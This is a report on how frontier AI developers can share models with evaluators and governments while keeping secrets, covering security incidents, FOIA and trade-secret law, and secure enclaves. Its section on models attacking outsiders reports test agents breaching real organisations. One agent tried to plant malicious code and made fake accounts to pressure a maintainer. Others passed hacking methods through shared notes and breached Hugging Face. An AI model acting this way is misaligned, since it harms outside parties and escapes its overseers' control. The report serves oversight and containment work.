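**Theft from the evaluator.** METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. In the first, in March, attackers stole an API key, a code that lets its holder use a company's models over the internet. They got it from an app that a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running on a personal cloud server. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) explains that a flaw had silently turned off the app's login check. The attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks. The key worked only for models already on public sale, so they learned no developer's secrets.

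The May incident came closer to a leak. METR had accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its public website, and a bug made unpublished evaluation data accessible. The database also contained sensitive model data that should not have been there. An independent security researcher found the problem and reported it. Attackers probing METR's systems at the time had reached the same entry point, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the bug. METR (2026) described both incidents as near-misses and said it believed that no sensitive information had been accessed.

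That conclusion rests on METR's own investigation, carried out with outside security consultants. Even so, the May incident is the best evidence for this part of the confidentiality objection. METR is among the most experienced private evaluators, and it still put sensitive data in the wrong database. The attackers also appear to have wanted unlawful access to frontier models, which suggests that evaluators attract thieves because developers trust them.

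Developers also give outsiders other than evaluators access to unreleased or restricted models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the network equipment maker Cisco and the security company Dragos were among those with a preview of Mythos. Brundage and colleagues write that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. Developers can clearly tolerate outside access, although they can choose those partners more freely than they can choose a government.

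A company can copy some of a stronger model's abilities without stealing anything from the developer's computers, by collecting the model's answers to many questions and training its own model on them. This is called distillation. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models in an advisory, according to The Next Web. Reuters later reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

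Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, gives developers little reason to refuse a test, because any customer can collect those outputs after release. An evaluator gets them a few weeks earlier. The extra risk comes from giving evaluators hidden reasoning text and answers from a version with reduced safeguards, which ordinary customers don't see. Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

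**Use by the government.** A government that receives a model for testing might also want to use it. The National Security Agency (NSA), whose director sets the threshold for covered frontier models, breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and a model that no longer refuses hacking tasks could help with both. American agencies have already used Anthropic's technology, working with the company to look for weaknesses in classified government systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner told a hearing, "This tool broke into almost all of our classified systems," and attributed the information to the head of the NSA.

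This was defensive work done with the developer's cooperation, and it is not evidence that any agency has used a test copy for anything other than evaluation. But Anthropic has also raised concerns about how the American military would use its AI, so it has an interest in limiting what the government may do with a test copy.

### When models under test attacked outsiders

In the summer of 2026 several developers and evaluators disclosed that models had attacked real organisations during security tests. On 28 July UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. UK AISI had given AI agents a hacking challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

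*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan noted that these came from a few connected patterns of behaviour rather than 19 separate incidents. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI (2026) later said the incident caused no real-world harm.

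UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking. It had not told the agents to keep away from outside systems, and it could not monitor the evaluation in real time. The challenge was also nearly impossible, which may have led the agents to try unusual methods. UK AISI has since tightened its internet controls and worked on real-time monitoring.

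Kelley (2026) reported in *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* that three Claude models had received internet access by mistake during security evaluations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). The contractor Irregular said its misconfiguration in the case of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the same type of error that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and stressed that the model had not escaped from a sealed environment. At OpenAI, agents evaluating an unreleased model shared partial hacking methods through notes they left for one another in an internal software repository. They went on to breach Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

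In these incidents, models reached systems they should not have reached, but the published accounts do not describe a rival obtaining a developer's secrets. The incidents still matter to a company deciding whether to hand over a model, because an evaluator that cannot keep a model inside its test environment may also struggle to keep intruders out. The press also names the developer's model as the attacker when something goes wrong, even if someone else ran the test.

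Keeping the model in-house would not remove the danger, because OpenAI's agents caused their breach from inside the company. The incidents are a stronger argument for better containment at both developers and evaluators than for refusing to test.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

The clearest conflict between confidentiality and public knowledge came in November 2026, over how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. This study of how the company does research required far more information than an ordinary pre-deployment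 test.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3. The study's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and let METR disclose that it had done so and say whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help other AI developers move faster.

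That is a serious reason, because details of what speeds up research could help rivals catch up and could also help the whole industry move faster than its safety work. But the redactions leave readers with the conclusion and little means of checking it. On one of the main public measures, a combined index of test scores, the speed-up is 1.9 times, and other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The full evidence might not have settled the question either, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

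The company under assessment also has a conflict of interest when it decides what to remove. Anthropic published a risk report in August, and METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the two. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

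The small difference matters because Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. It is hard to see how the more cautious wording would have helped a rival train a better model. Cotra noted that Anthropic wrote in a securities filing, in the week of METR's publications, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold of twice the earlier pace. Cotra interpreted METR's report to mean that the company had already crossed it.

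Opinions differ on whether getting a report justified letting Anthropic redact it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions if they were necessary to get a report, but also wanted Congress to subpoena the full version. Without the right to redact, Anthropic might have refused METR access altogether, and the public would have learned less.

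Outside assessment does not always produce such a conflict. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR study of the risk that AI agents inside a company might escape its control. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The Anthropic study probably fared worse because the evidence on research speed was so closely tied to the training methods that rivals would most like to copy.

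### How much of the objection survives

The confidentiality objection is strong for weights, training methods and weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed. It is weak for release dates and most test results, and the risk of distillation adds little to it. Most government testing so far has used black-box access, sometimes with safeguards reduced, so of the three strong cases it mainly involves unfixed weaknesses, which tests are partly meant to find.

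The confidentiality objection is stronger when evaluators ask for internal documents or a copy of the weights, or when their security is doubtful. After METR's near-miss in May, a developer can reasonably ask how an evaluator stores data before sharing anything with it. This concern is a reason to negotiate the terms of a test, and would justify refusing one only if the evaluator could not meet those terms.

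## How well does the law protect what developers submit?

American law protects developers fairly well against the government publishing their secrets, but much less well against officials using a submitted model for other purposes or taking what they learned to a new employer. Congress wrote the main statutes before anyone tested AI models, and they cover this kind of testing unevenly.

### The American statutes

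The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information that they learn through their work. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the act covers trade secrets, processes, operations and "style of work", among other things. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be dismissed. A CAISI evaluator who told a rival how a developer's safeguards work would almost certainly break this law.

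Only the government can prosecute violations of the Trade Secrets Act. The Justice Department's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived manual for prosecutors, lists what they must prove, including that the defendant was a federal officer or employee and disclosed confidential information. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue under the Act. A company can still ask a court to block an agency release that would violate it.

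The Act leaves several risks unaddressed. It bans disclosure "not authorized by law", so another statute or a valid regulation can permit disclosures it would otherwise forbid. It does not restrict use, so it would not stop an agency from running a test copy of a model for its own hacking. It also does not clearly stop information from passing between parts of the government. NIST has announced that evaluators from other agencies may join CAISI's tests, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

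It is doubtful that the Act covers a government evaluator who discloses a developer's secrets after joining a rival. The Act applies to anyone who discloses a secret while "being" a federal officer or employee, but its clause on private-sector staff on loan to an agency covers anyone who "is or was" assigned there. The difference suggests that former federal employees are not covered. The developer might instead sue the evaluator and the new employer under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, though that law exempts lawful activity by the government itself.

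The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, with nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", as reproduced in the *Statutory Appendix* filed in a 2019 Supreme Court case. FOIA exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. For business secrets, however, the Trade Secrets Act generally does require it, because the Act prohibits releases that no law authorises.

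Exemption 4 may not protect test results, because it covers only information "obtained from a person", a term that includes companies but not federal agencies. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Federal Reserve could not use the exemption to withhold details of its own emergency loans, since it had generated that information itself. CAISI likewise runs its own tests and writes its own findings. A developer could argue that the findings reveal facts about its confidential model, but no court appears to have decided the question for an AI evaluation.

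#### Does CAISI use research agreements that would help?

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, would largely close this gap. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside partner contribute resources to joint research. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* forbids disclosure of trade secrets and confidential business information that the laboratory obtains from the partner. It also lets the laboratory's director protect the results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential had they come from the partner. That protection can include exemption from FOIA.

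The protection for results is optional, so a developer would want it written into the agreement. The provision sets no penalty of its own for a leak. A CRADA also normally gives the government a free licence to use inventions that the partner's employees make under the agreement, which a developer might not want to grant.

CAISI's agreements with developers are probably not CRADAs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI memorandums of understanding, and a spokesperson used the same term to Axios in 2026. NIST's May 2026 announcement about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not specify a legal form. However, NIST's *Announcement* (2026) called an agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for evaluating confidential models and data, a CRADA.

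However, the statutory definition covers almost any agreement, whatever its label, under which a federal laboratory and a partner both contribute resources, such as staff or equipment, to "specified research or development efforts". A memorandum that sets up joint research on test methods might qualify, but a routine check of a finished model is harder to describe as research. CAISI has not published the agreements, so outsiders can't tell which description fits them better.

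### Does volunteering information earn it more protection?

A dispute over nuclear safety reports once shaped how the law protected information that companies gave the government voluntarily. After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities set up an institute that wrote candid reports on problems at their plants. The institute gave the reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission not release them. A public-interest group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

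In 1992, courts treated business information as confidential only if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the submitter's competitive position. That year, in *Critical Mass v. NRC*, the federal appeals court in Washington kept this test for information that the government compels companies to submit. It adopted a test that is easier to meet for information that companies volunteer, which is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. Critical Mass, the group that sued, warned that agencies and industry could keep reports secret by calling them voluntary. The court replied that FOIA does not oblige an agency to use its powers in whatever way makes the most information public.

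*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019) removed most of the difference. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food-stamp payments. The Supreme Court rejected the requirement of substantial competitive harm and gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning. Commercial information now qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner that it will stay private. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is required.

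A developer that volunteers a model therefore gets little more protection under Exemption 4 than one that is required to submit. But it may more easily get an assurance of privacy, because it can refuse to submit without one, while a developer under a mandate has to accept whatever the statute or regulation provides.

Another requirement still applies to both. Since 2016, an agency has been able to withhold a record only if it foresees harm from releasing it or another law prohibits the release. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a case about clinical-trial data, an appeals court interpreted this to mean harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests. An agency could easily show such harm for an unreleased model's training recipe, but not for a score that the developer has already published in a system card.

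### When the government must pay

Pesticide makers must send health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they can sell a product. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such data, and it objected to a 1978 law that let the agency use the data to assess rivals' products and make some of the data public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property. The Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property, can therefore apply to them.

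Monsanto's claim to compensation depended on what the government had promised when the company submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets, so publishing those data or using them to help a rival could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted before 1972, when there was no such guarantee, or after 1978, when the law set out in advance how the EPA might use companies' data. The Court also held that the Trade Secrets Act was not itself a promise of confidentiality.

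A developer that wants this protection should get an explicit promise before it hands anything over. Even then, the law may offer only compensation afterwards. The Court refused to block the EPA's use of the data because Monsanto could seek compensation later. The pesticide guarantee also came from a statute, and it is uncertain whether a memorandum or an unpublished framework would have the same legal force. Breaking a binding contract, however, would give the developer a separate claim.

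### What the executive order promises

Executive Order 14409 made government access to a covered frontier model conditional on "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, use, nondisclosure and intellectual property protection. The requirements on use may be the most valuable to developers, because the Trade Secrets Act does not limit what the government does with a model internally. The insider-risk requirements cover another real concern, the evaluator's own staff.

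But the order does not define "appropriate" and leaves the details to the voluntary framework. The clause applies when a developer gives the government access to a covered model, but the order attaches no similar condition to the earlier stage, when a developer asks whether its model is covered. The order also sets no confidentiality terms for the trusted partners that get the model next, and it does not require the government to delete its notes or results once its access ends.

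Another part of the order directs agencies to share their assessments of models' hacking abilities "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". This probably means showing each developer the results for its own models. But the wording does not rule out sharing a developer's results with a rival, so a careful lawyer would ask for a written commitment not to do so.

A developer could not sue to enforce any of this under the order, which creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States. Developers would need enforceable terms in a separate agreement. An executive order also cannot create a new FOIA exemption, because only Congress can.

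The framework may contain good terms, but the White House has not made it public. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the text on 7 August 2026 and sued on 1 September. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and the framework's legal authority, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

The government produced 132 pages that month, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, called the result "very partly" revealing. In late October the government refused to release the main documents, despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

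Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, under the exemptions for national security, internal deliberation and information that another statute keeps secret. The government also withheld 28 records, mostly emails, that told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. It cited Exemption 4, among others, for these records because the partners' names came from the companies' confidential customer lists.

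In refusing, the government used Exemption 4 to protect the kind of commercial information that developers worry about, and it did so under pressure from a lawsuit. But the refusal also prevents a company outside the process from checking the confidentiality terms before deciding whether to join.

### European and British rules

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others involved in applying the Act to keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential. Authorities may request only the data strictly necessary to assess a risk, and they must secure the data and delete them once they no longer need them. EU officials also have a treaty duty of professional secrecy, and a company can sue the EU for damage that its institutions cause. Executive Order 14409 contains nothing as specific as Article 78.

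Article 78 has limits. It preserves the exceptions in EU trade-secrets law for whistleblowers and press freedom. The EU's own freedom-of-information rules protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, a balancing test that Exemption 4 lacks. In *PTC Therapeutics v. EMA* (2020), the EU's highest court upheld the medicines regulator's decision to release a redacted clinical-trial report over the company's objection.

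Britain has no equivalent of Article 78 for UK AISI, so a developer relies mainly on the terms it negotiates and the general law on breach of confidence. British freedom-of-information law has a strong exemption for information that a public body received in confidence. As in America, the exemption applies less clearly to UK AISI's own findings, which the institute did not receive from the developer. A separate exemption for commercial interests could cover them, but officials must weigh it against the public interest.

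Information that developers submit can also reach the British government. In 2024 the American institute said it would give developers feedback "in close collaboration" with its British partner. The Trade Secrets Act does not bind British officials, because they are not employees of the United States, so a developer that agrees to joint testing needs confidentiality terms with both governments.

### Can regulators keep valuable secrets for decades?

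The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long received detailed manufacturing information from drug companies, and federal law forbids its staff to reveal trade secrets they learn that way. The hormone drug Premarin went on sale in the United States in 1942, and its maker kept the extraction process secret for decades after the patents expired. A small rival eventually obtained the process, and in *Wyeth v. Natural Biologics* (2003) a federal court traced the leak to a retired scientist who had worked for Premarin's maker.

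Regulators have sometimes failed to protect confidential information. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a drug maker alleged that the agency had posted its manufacturing secrets on a public website for about five months, and an appeals court allowed its claim for damages to proceed. Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist, made more than $3 million by trading shares on confidential information about drug approvals and went to prison for it in 2012. In 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and later leaked documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine.

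These cases are few compared with the number of drugs that regulators have reviewed, though some leaks must have gone unnoticed. They suggest that a well-run regulator can keep valuable secrets for decades, with occasional failures. CAISI is small and has a much shorter record.

A leak would also hurt an AI developer in ways a drug maker can partly avoid. Patents often stop rivals from copying a medicine they know how to make, and American law stops generic competitors from relying on a new drug's trial data for several years. American law also gives makers of new pesticides ten years of exclusive use of their data. An AI developer whose training method leaked would usually have no comparable period of protection.

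### A competitor asks for the test report

Suppose a developer gives CAISI an unreleased model and a confidential description of its safeguards. CAISI tests the model and writes a report, which a competitor then requests under FOIA. The competitor does not have to give a reason, and CAISI cannot refuse simply because the request comes from a rival.

CAISI has 20 working days to respond, though it can extend the deadline and agencies often miss it. Under a 1987 executive order, CAISI must normally notify the developer before releasing any information in the report that the developer marked as confidential, and allow time for objections. CAISI then reviews the report piece by piece, because it must release any parts it can reasonably separate from the exempt ones.

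| Part of the report | Rule that matters most | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard details from the developer's documents | Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act | CAISI withholds them |
| Weaknesses that CAISI found | The national-security exemption, if the findings are classified; otherwise Exemption 4, with doubt about "obtained from a person" | CAISI probably withholds them |
| Unpublished test scores | The same doubt under Exemption 4; up to five years' protection if the agreement is a CRADA that provides for it | Uncertain |
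| Scores already in the developer's system card | No confidentiality left to protect | CAISI releases them |
| Drafts and staff recommendations | The exemption for internal deliberation | CAISI withholds most of them |

If CAISI refuses, the competitor can appeal within the agency and then sue. The judge reviews the refusal afresh, and the government has to prove that an exemption applies. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) shows what a determined requester asks for, including an index that justifies each refusal and an estimate of how much of each document is exempt.

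If CAISI instead decides to release the disputed scores, the developer can sue to stop it before the release. This case is harder to win because the judge gives more weight to the agency's decision, but the Trade Secrets Act helps the developer if the scores fall under Exemption 4. By then the model will probably have been on sale for months, and the scores will be less useful to the competitor.

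CAISI might also send the unredacted report by mistake. The developer could then seek damages, as Jerome Stevens did, or sue for breach of the testing agreement if its terms are binding. But the competitor would still know how the safeguards work, and the developer would have to change them.

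## Can a model be tested without revealing its secrets?

Legal protections provide punishment or compensation after a secret has leaked. Technical and physical protections are meant to keep secrets from reaching the other party in the first place. They have to work in both directions, because the evaluator also has to keep its test questions from the developer.

Test questions often end up in training data, sometimes by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions for roughly half of 31 models, and a later study in which leaks inflated scores, more so for larger models. Other questions are classified, such as the benchmark used to decide whether a model is covered under Executive Order 14409, so officials can't enter them on a company's ordinary servers.

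Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, a Google DeepMind announcement, that traditionally either the evaluator has had to hand over its prompts or the developer has had to hand over its weights. Usually the evaluator has handed over its prompts. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret. Bucknall and colleagues argued in 2025 that existing methods are worst at protecting evaluators' secrets.

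### Interfaces that the developer controls

In the usual and cheapest method, the model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and the evaluator sends prompts over the internet and reads the answers. The developer can issue accounts that expire on a set date, limit each account to the functions the evaluator needs, and log the evaluator's activity.

The evaluator's questions have much weaker protection. Their confidentiality depends on a contract and often on a "zero-logging" arrangement, in which the developer agrees not to store the prompts. Isaac and colleagues write that such safeguards have long kept outside prompts confidential. Trask and colleagues reply that prompts could still slip into later training by mistake. Neither group cites a case in which a zero-logging arrangement failed. The evaluator also has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one the developer plans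 to release.

Some grey-box and white-box tools also work through an interface, but their detailed outputs reveal more about the model. Charnock and colleagues cite research on recovering some of a model's parameters, or even its weights, from its internal signals. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting the number of queries or rounding the figures the interface returns, but this makes the test less precise.

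An evaluator's login is a weak point. The key that attackers stole from METR gave access only to models already on sale, but a key to an unreleased model would be worth much more. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes stolen credentials and access that outlasts the test among its seven categories of risk. The paper was written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project, which covered private evaluators but not government ones.

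### Company premises and isolated machines

An interface does little to protect internal documents, which a reader can copy or photograph. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators read them at the company's offices or on monitored company laptops. The most sensitive documents might go only to a few members of the team, under a stricter nondisclosure agreement. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see the other side's confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Charnock and colleagues also list escorts, staff screening and reading rooms.

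These precautions are a burden on staff time more than on budgets. Someone at the developer has to prepare the files, supervise the visitors and answer their questions, often in the busy weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may have few people experienced in such work, and that those people may be too busy. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate the whole evaluation.

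Working on the developer's premises can make it harder for evaluators to keep their own secrets, because the developer can see every question they ask on a monitored laptop. Brundage and colleagues also want test environments that the developer can neither watch nor influence. An evaluator may therefore need a monitored set-up for reading the company's documents and a private one for running its own tests.

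The opposite arrangement is to bring the model to the evaluator and run it on a machine with no connection to outside networks. If that machine is in a government building, even classified questions stay hidden from the developer. But the developer then has to trust the government to guard the weights, use them only for testing and delete them afterwards. For a developer, the most important term in the American framework is probably whether the government receives the weights of submitted models or only a protected connection to them. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders don't know which it is.

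Isolation also limits what a test can measure. UK AISI gave agents internet access in its summer 2026 hacking tests because real attackers have it, and some agents then attacked outsiders. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after improving its security with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

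A sandbox, or sealed-off software environment, can still reveal information about the evaluator. In an experiment that UK AISI described in April 2026, staff put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. If a developer's model did the same, the developer could learn these details by reading the transcript.

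### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory while processing it, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The enclave can also prove to outsiders which program it is running, a process called attestation.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of that layer changes. The chip signs the list of fingerprints, and anyone can check the signature against certificates that the manufacturer publishes. Users compare the fingerprints with those of the software they expect, and send their data only if they all match. This works best when the software is open and reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it from the source code and get the same fingerprints.

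The user still has to trust the chip maker, whose lowest-level software is closed, and assume that it will not collude with the cloud company. Enclaves have also had security flaws. Researchers have attacked earlier designs by causing hardware faults and inferring secrets from side effects such as timing.

A further problem arises when the developer's code and the evaluator's code are both confidential, because each side needs to know that the other's code will not leak its data. Trask and colleagues propose that each side show most of its code and black out the sensitive parts. The enclave would then check that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of those operations can send data anywhere.

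#### The 2024 trial

Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined first tried an enclave for AI evaluation in 2024, using OpenMined's PySyft software on Microsoft's cloud. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old and openly available model, stood in for Anthropic's own. The test data were five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that.

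Neither side risked a real secret, and the setup did not hide the model's architecture. The trial mainly showed that human review and approval of the code took far longer than the computing.

#### The 2026 pilot, step by step

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect. DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller closed models. The evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing and employs Brundage. It used questions that no model had processed before, from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

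Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The two sides agree to a test. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and test code.
2. One side rents an enclave and starts it. This gives that side the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed list of fingerprints and checks them.
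4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side can upload a dummy version of its model or benchmark for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real files over an encrypted connection, with parts of the code blacked out if necessary.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side the two agreed on.

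In the pilot, AVERI encrypted the prompts, then decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff evaluate them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers, and AVERI could not see the weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

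The paper gives no scores, number of prompts or running time. It puts the enclave's computing overhead at less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 post by NVIDIA, which makes the chip, and not from measurements in the pilot. Staff of the participating organisations wrote the paper, so it is their own account of how well the protection worked.

They acknowledge gaps in the set-up. Gemini relies on proprietary operations missing from open-source libraries, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or check all of it against the agreed list, but it accepted the set-up anyway. Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the operating system, because building it requires private signing keys.

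A larger weakness is that the enclave ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI wanted to hide its questions from Google, the company it was testing, but that protection depended partly on Google. The 2024 trial used another company's cloud, and a developer without a cloud business would have to do the same. A government with classified questions would probably require at least an independent host.

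The pilot was also small. The model ran on a single NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, while the largest models need many processors working together. Trask and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as their next goal, but these would bring new risks because the timing of messages between processors could reveal something about the model. The pilot was also not a pre-deployment test. Google DeepMind had listed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as ready for large-scale use in July 2025, more than a year earlier, so although the weights were still secret, no release depended on the result.

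If evaluators hide their prompts, the developer also can't tell whether someone is misusing the model. This adds little risk when the model is already public, but evaluators often need a version with reduced safeguards. Charnock and colleagues mention the extreme case of an evaluator using such a version to plan a real cyberattack. A developer might agree to hidden prompts only if their number is capped or if they pass through an automatic filter that both sides have approved.

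Trask and colleagues write that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing does. Standard contracts and ready-made software could reduce that work. CAISI's agreement with OpenMined may help, since NIST plans to use OpenMined's PySyft software in evaluations and draw on the results for voluntary standards.

### Cryptographic proofs

Some methods rely on mathematics instead of trust in a chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its weights, run the evaluator's questions on its own computers, and attach to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. The evaluator would then know that the developer had not substituted a safer model. If the developer later proved that its public product used the same weights, the evaluator would also know that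 it had tested the released model.

This protects the weights and makes the result more credible, but the developer still reads the questions. To hide those too, the developer would have to compute on encrypted prompts, which is slower still. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists zero-knowledge proofs and secure multi-party computation among the established techniques that OpenMined draws on. In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a joint result without sharing their data.

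Both methods need far more computing than running the model does. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that privacy-preserving tools probably had to become more efficient on large computations before anyone could rely on them at scale. Both pilots used enclaves instead. Cryptographic proofs offer the strongest guarantee in theory but have so far been used least in practice.

### Matching the protection to the test

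How much of this machinery a test needs depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access: black-box access with basic information for minor updates or low-risk models, grey-box access for models with a significant jump in ability, and white-box access when a model's release depends on the result or when privacy tools can reliably support that access.

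They consider the middle level within developers' reach today, with interfaces, enclaves and nondisclosure agreements to handle the remaining risk. That seems right for interfaces, which developers have already used for fine-tuning. Their view of enclaves was optimistic, since the only pilot they could cite used GPT-2.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Access it needs | Protection that fits | How far anyone has shown it |
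|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model gives dangerous answers to a fixed set of questions | Black-box | An interface, or an enclave if the questions must stay secret | Interfaces are routine before release; an enclave has worked for one small, released model |
| Whether the safeguards withstand attack | Black-box, with details of the safeguards | An interface with expiring accounts, and supervised sessions for the details | OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes such access |
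| The upper limit of the model's abilities | Reduced safeguards, fine-tuning, token probabilities | An interface that limits queries | Developers have offered parts of this |
| Whether the model has a hidden trigger or underperforms on purpose | White-box | A restricted interface, the developer's premises, or an enclave in principle | On open-weight models only, as of January 2026 |
| What the training data contain | The dataset, or answers to questions about it | Supervised reading, or approved remote queries | A trial on one non-public dataset |
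| How the company does its research | Staff and internal documents | The developer's premises, with redaction of the published report | METR's study of Anthropic |

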